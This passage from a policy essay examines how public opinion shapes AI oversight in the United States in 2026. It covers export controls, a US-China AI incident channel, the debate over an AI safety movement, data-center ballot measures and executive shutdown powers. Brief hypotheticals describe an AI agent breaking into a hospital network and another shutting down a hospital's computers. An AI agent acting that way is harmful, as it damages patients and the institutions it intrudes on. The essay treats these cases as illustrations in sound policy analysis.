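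This is a good example of Kingdon's policy window, but a weak example of voters controlling foreign policy. The sponsors were already alarmed and had proposals ready when the scandal gave them an opportunity. The Democrats' election victory may also have helped, because the next speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the restrictions. But people who voted for Democrats because of grocery prices or data centers weren't asking for controls on chipmaking equipment.

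Fear of China doesn't even reliably lead people to support export controls. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman appeals to that fear to argue against all three bills. He voted in 1998 to restrict exports of American satellites, and says this encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. His satellite example is a fair warning, but export controls may not have caused Huawei's growth, because China had reasons to want its own chips anyway.

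The bills would do very little for oversight of frontier research in the United States. American officials could learn where an exported chip is in Malaysia without learning anything about a training run in Texas. The stronger link to domestic oversight is indirect. If the controls preserved a long American lead, the warning about China would become less persuasive, and Congress could impose slower and stricter safety checks at home. But a politician who wanted the lead for its own sake might never agree to give up any of it for safety.

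### The dialogue with Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the talks by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China described the agreement as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and trade.

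Public opinion probably had little influence on Trump's decision to talk to China. Most Republicans had told Fox in May that they preferred to act independently, and the trade negotiations gave both leaders a reason to look cooperative. The September warnings from AI executives may have mattered more, but the timing alone can't distinguish their influence from that of trade or the approaching election. If Republican support for coordination rises in the next poll, voters may be taking their cue from Trump's decision to negotiate.

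In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had established the dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This aim is modest and concerns release more than research. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In his view, America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

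Even this modest channel gives both governments a reason to watch their own companies more closely. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, no federal law would require the company to tell Washington. The White House might first hear about the break-in from Beijing, even though the channel was meant to let Washington warn Beijing.

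A president who wanted the channel to work could therefore support mandatory reporting without conceding anything to people who want AI development to slow down. Competition with China, usually an argument against more domestic monitoring, would become an argument for it. But this depends on how the two governments define an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would leave out most accidents that stay inside a laboratory.

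### When pressure at home helps a negotiator

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table, and at the other she needs enough support at home to approve and carry out the deal. Putnam called the agreements that would get this support a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

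In this invented example, 0 is an agreement with no limits on AI research and 100 is one that requires both governments to approve every training run. China would accept anything from 10 to 40.

| American politics | Deals the United States could approve | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Little public interest, with industry opposed | 0 to 5 | None |
| Public worried about AI and open to a deal | 0 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
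| Public also punishes leaders for a token deal | 25 to 45 | 25 to 40 |
| Public accepts only something close to a halt | 60 to 90 | None |
| Public worried about AI but more afraid of China | 0 to 8 | None |

Public worry helps in the second row because it lets the president accept limits that industry would otherwise have blocked. In the third row, it also improves her bargaining position. She can tell Chinese leaders that a weak deal would fail at home, and if they believe her, they have to offer more. But if voters refuse anything short of a halt, she can't get a deal.

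Freedom from public opinion is therefore not always an advantage for a leader. Trump could agree to the September dialogue without much domestic support, but he couldn't credibly tell Xi that American voters demanded something stronger, because they were split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with any other country. A treaty would also be hard to get through the Senate. Even if all 56 members of the new Democratic majority voted for it, it would need the votes of 11 Republicans, whose voters lean toward acting independently.

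The model also depends on the leader wanting a deal. Putnam noted that a negotiator can usually refuse an agreement that her country would accept. Congress can't negotiate with China in the president's place. If a president thinks any limit on American companies is a mistake, public pressure can still persuade him to hold talks, as it may have persuaded Reagan in 1982, but he can let them drag on until attention fades.

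If Congress unilaterally halted American training runs, the president would have less to offer China in return for halting its own. Kennedy faced a similar problem in June 1963 and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Congress could write an AI pause on the same terms, to begin only if China adopted one and to end if China broke it. But Kennedy had instruments that could detect a distant explosion, and neither government has an equivalent for a training run.

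## Can raising awareness weaken or misdirect oversight?

A campaign can make millions of people worry about AI without getting anyone to supervise frontier research. It can also make things worse, if the worry produces a clumsy law or convinces generals that they need the technology first. People who fear an AI catastrophe therefore disagree about whether to make AI a mass political issue. So far, much of the public's energy has gone into fighting data centers, which has probably not helped or harmed oversight of research much. The more dangerous side effects have come mainly from alarmed officials, whom a quieter campaign would alarm too.

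### The case for keeping it quiet

In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that attention to AI won't necessarily become attention to its gravest risks. Once voters care about an issue, politicians connect it to whatever they were already campaigning on. Bernie Sanders, for example, can present AI as one more case of corporations out of control. Suppose a recession begins the month after a company releases a powerful model. Voters could blame AI for the layoffs, whatever the real cause, and Congress could tax companies for using it, but officials would still learn nothing about training runs. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Jasmine Sun makes the related point that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it.

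Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution, will never pass without public pressure. But he thinks frontier research needs precise rules, because a slightly wrong rule can have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, strict conditions on releasing a model might lead a company to keep its best models for internal use, where outsiders can't examine them.

A mass movement would also struggle to change its demands, as Leicht pointed out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Members join for a fixed goal and may see any change as betrayal. A movement formed to halt AI development at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and switch to a new proposal when the old one stops helping. AI safety campaigners can't judge their proposals this way because they can't count the catastrophes that didn't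 happen.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, criticized people who assumed society would ignore AI risk until it was too late. After Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Park summit, he expected substantial regulation whether or not campaigners pushed for it, so he urged them to work on its quality. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

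Barnett's main evidence is much weaker now, because Trump revoked Biden's order about 15 months after it was issued and Congress still hasn't replaced it. But Barnett's deadline is years away, and three states have passed laws on frontier AI.

His example of bad regulation is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which had strong support from both parties. It banned people from bypassing digital locks even for legal purposes, and critics say it discouraged security research. An AI law could repeat the mistake by banning anyone from bypassing a model's safeguards, including the researchers who test whether the safeguards work. However, the entertainment industry had lobbied for the copyright law and few voters had heard of it, which suggests that Congress can write bad technology law without pressure from a frightened public.

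### The case for a movement

Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, give the opposing case for PauseAI, a group that wants a global halt to advanced AI development. They imagine an excellent briefing that convinces a member of the European Parliament, who then does nothing because industry is pressing her the other way and her constituents write to her about other things. They say they saw this happen at their Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Bricmont is only one politician, and her request may have been a polite way to decline.

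The argument over Trump's June order fits their account better, because technology leaders got the order weakened while voters hardly featured.

Leicht argues that companies should compromise out of self-interest, because if they block every moderate rule, advocates will turn to populists, who will write worse ones. But this threat will only persuade companies if they believe that a movement exists or soon will, so his quiet negotiations may depend on other people campaigning publicly.

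Leicht also admits that he is uneasy about delaying the public's say, but he argues that elected officials are entitled to work out a solution first and let voters judge it afterward. Representative government often works that way, but voters can't judge the White House's framework for testing models because the White House has not published it.

Much of this dispute depends on how likely quiet negotiation is to produce a precise law, and how likely a law won by public campaigning is to be precise. Suppose a precise law is worth 10 points and a badly aimed one does 5 points of harm. If quiet negotiation has a 30% chance of producing the precise law and otherwise produces nothing, it is worth 3 points on average. A public campaign that raises the chance of getting some law to 60% does better only if that law has more than a two-thirds chance of being precise. But if industry can block nearly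 everything in private, so that quiet negotiation has only a 10% chance, the campaign does better even if its law has a slightly less than even chance of being precise.

California provides some evidence for each side. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its public support, and after an expert report, he signed a law that requires much less of developers.

The table separates what had happened by early December 2026 from what remains conjecture.

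| What could go wrong | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Attention settles on a nearer target | Dozens of local limits on data centers | That they took support away from oversight of research |
| The parties divide | A partisan gap on slowing AI and on extinction | That campaigners caused it |
| Rules are hasty or give the executive too much power | Disputed data-center limits, and arbitrary treatment of Anthropic | A hasty federal law on frontier research |
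| Officials want the power for themselves | More military use and secret testing | A secret government project, or faster research because of warnings |

### Data centers as a substitute

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of 44 successful restrictions. About half the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned them altogether.

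The measures dealt with power demand, size, land use, local consent, financial incentives and the pace of approvals. None addressed what the computers do. A town that limits a data center to 25 megawatts still doesn't know whether a company is training a dangerous model there.

Public attention to AI has therefore clearly settled on data centers, a more immediate concern, but it is less clear that this set back oversight of research. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, says in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people he visited brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Without data centers, they would probably have complained about some other expense rather than asked for inspections of training runs.

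Raising awareness could more plausibly misdirect legislators' time. In November, the Senate advanced its bill on data centers' power costs, while the FRONTIER Act made no progress. A senator who voted for that bill can tell worried constituents that she has done something about AI.

The best reply is that people angry about other things can be useful allies, especially for blocking a proposal. Leicht attributes the Senate's 99-to-1 vote in 2025 against the moratorium on state AI laws to genuine opposition from across the political spectrum. The opponents, who ranged from Nashville artists to followers of Steve Bannon, had little in common beyond disliking the moratorium. If it had passed, California might not have been able to enforce the frontier AI law that Newsom signed that September.

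Allies find it harder to agree on what a new law should say. Sanders has tried to combine the two causes in one bill. *contra leicht on ai pauses* quotes a summary of his proposed data-center moratorium, which would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from existential risks. The export ban is a real concession to people who fear catastrophe, but it wouldn't show officials what American laboratories are doing.

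### Will the parties divide?

Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about slowing AI, and the midterms gave candidates a reason to widen the gap. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him. Trump said that communities rejecting data centers would become "backwards and poor". Ohio voters seem less divided than the candidates. In an October poll cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Trump won Ohio in the last three presidential elections, so many of his voters must have supported the ban.

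In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US said that AI campaigners must keep their issue from becoming partisan, as climate change did in the United States. If frontier oversight became a Democratic cause, more public attention could make it harder to enact, because Democrats would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

However, nobody has shown that campaigners caused the partisan division. Trump has his own reasons for opposing a slowdown. Working quietly doesn't prevent partisanship either. Transformer counts Biden's executive order among the successes of AI safety insiders, but Trump still revoked it. Meanwhile, in an election year, the Illinois House passed an audit law with no votes against it.

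Leicht also worries that officials will hold a movement's most extreme members against everyone who works on AI safety. In 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist. The man linked to a later attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

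Violence could badly damage the movement, but disruptive tactics sometimes help moderates. The group Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes.

### Hasty rules and a powerful executive

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process they called an availability cascade, in which public alarm can reinforce itself until the government responds, even if the danger is small. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. A news story therefore makes the danger seem more likely, so people talk about it more, and journalists write more stories. Some people with no information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, and some who have doubts keep quiet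 because they don't want to look callous.

Suppose an AI agent shuts down one hospital's computers. At a town meeting, Ann says every hospital is in danger. Ben knows nothing about hospitals, but he trusts Ann and agrees. Carla runs a hospital's computer network and thinks she could restore it within an hour, but a patient's family is in the room, so she says nothing. Their senator hears two people demanding action and nobody objecting, although the only expert there disagrees.

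One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Publicity about it in 1978 led to evacuations and helped create an expensive federal program to clean up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm was too weak to justify the reaction, and they wanted expert review and cost-benefit analysis to keep alarm from turning directly into law. But social pressure can also hide a serious danger if people who fear it stay silent to avoid looking foolish.

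Opposition to data centers could be partly a cascade. It grew quickly in 2026, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says popular claims about data centers' power and water use don't match reality. But people who live beside a data center know about its noise firsthand. There is stronger evidence that some of the rules were careless. National Law Review notes critics' complaints that limits of around 25 megawatts are hard to measure and rely on outdated figures for the size of an average facility.

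Fear of AI catastrophe doesn't look like a cascade so far, because it barely grew during a year of alarming news and hasn't led to a federal law.

The Cato Institute is more concerned about what the executive would do with new powers. The government needs a way to stop a dangerous model quickly, but an official who can do that can also punish a company the president dislikes. This fear is reasonable, because the administration imposed its directive on Fable 5 during a dispute with Anthropic. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes another example. In mid-July, the Air Force ordered major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1. Within a month, it told them to disregard the order for now.

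Cato wants a judge to approve any shutdown, with a faster process for emergencies. The government would have to prove its case, and the law would name one responsible agency and a clear threshold. For the threshold, Cato points to a draft bill by Anthropic that uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act.

These are good safeguards, but a threshold based on deaths is only easy to apply after people have died. Before then, officials have to predict what a model might do, and a judge would struggle to check a prediction based on classified tests.

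Cato's objection also applies to the current situation. The administration acted against Anthropic without a new law or pressure from voters. If public alarm led to a well-drafted law, the president could have less discretion than he has now. The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders might have this effect, although the bill would leave the decision to a cabinet member, which Cato opposes.

### When officials want the dangerous thing

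Officials who are warned that a model is dangerous also learn that it is powerful. Mythos was alarming because it was good at finding software flaws, and the same skill made it useful. Senior officials at the National Security Agency argued for keeping access to it because fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. Officials were also testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks.

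A famous precedent is the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein and written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States eventually built one itself. But Einstein also asked the government to speed up nuclear research, while most people who warn about AI today don't ask it to speed up AI research.

Awareness of AI's dangers can't fully explain the government's interest in racing. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a memorandum in which the defense secretary ordered the military to become "AI-first" and referred to "the AI arms race". The secretary signed it on January 9, three months before Anthropic revealed Mythos.

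Mythos may still have increased the urgency. In June, Trump issued a memorandum calling for highly secure computing facilities and for the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The newspaper also quotes Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, as saying that the risk of not leading is great. His task force is supposed to assess AI's dangers, but Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* describes its job as maintaining American dominance.

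Some of the government's growing knowledge of frontier models is secret. In August, the National Security Agency's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part in voluntary testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). More access could improve monitoring, because the agency would learn about dangers that companies might otherwise not disclose. But if the agency also wants to use new models, it has a reason not to delay them.

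A secret government project to build advanced AI remains conjecture. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches humans at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that officials might seek more control as they learn about AI's importance for national security. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to take so much computing hardware that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that experts disagree about how likely a centralized project is. Officials could learn almost everything about the research in such a project, but the government would be overseeing its own work.

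This danger depends on what officials believe, so keeping AI out of elections would not remove it, and the private briefings that Leicht prefers could make it worse. Public attention might help, since most voters prefer careful development to racing China and might object to a secret race if they heard about it.

### What preparation could change

Both sides of the dispute want more preparation. Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement has to exist before an opportunity arrives, because there won't be time to build one afterward. Leicht wants advocates to develop and circulate proposals before politicians need them. He thinks this takes few resources compared with a public campaign.

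Preparation could help most when public attention is misdirected. The Cato Institute proposes a national database of data centers' energy and water use, noise and pollution. Congress could add a question about whether anyone has used the facility to train a model above a certain size. Public anger about electricity bills would then help officials find large training runs, but only if someone had drafted the question before the committee voted.

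Drafting an emergency law in advance could also make it less dangerous. Legislators writing a shutdown power in the week after a disaster might forget to include an expiry date or a role for judges, while a draft prepared earlier could include both. Someone would have to keep revising the draft, though, because a threshold that covers only the most powerful models today may cover ordinary ones in two years.

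Party conflict is harder to prepare for. Obernolte and Trahan wrote a bipartisan bill months before the election, and by the end of November they no longer agreed on what it should contain.

Safeguards for a government AI project would be the hardest to add late. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends agreed conditions for stopping work, a protected way for technical staff to object, and an expert board that could refuse to let the project train a new model. Congress would have to give the board that authority. Most members could debate this openly now, but they might not know about a secret project once it existed.
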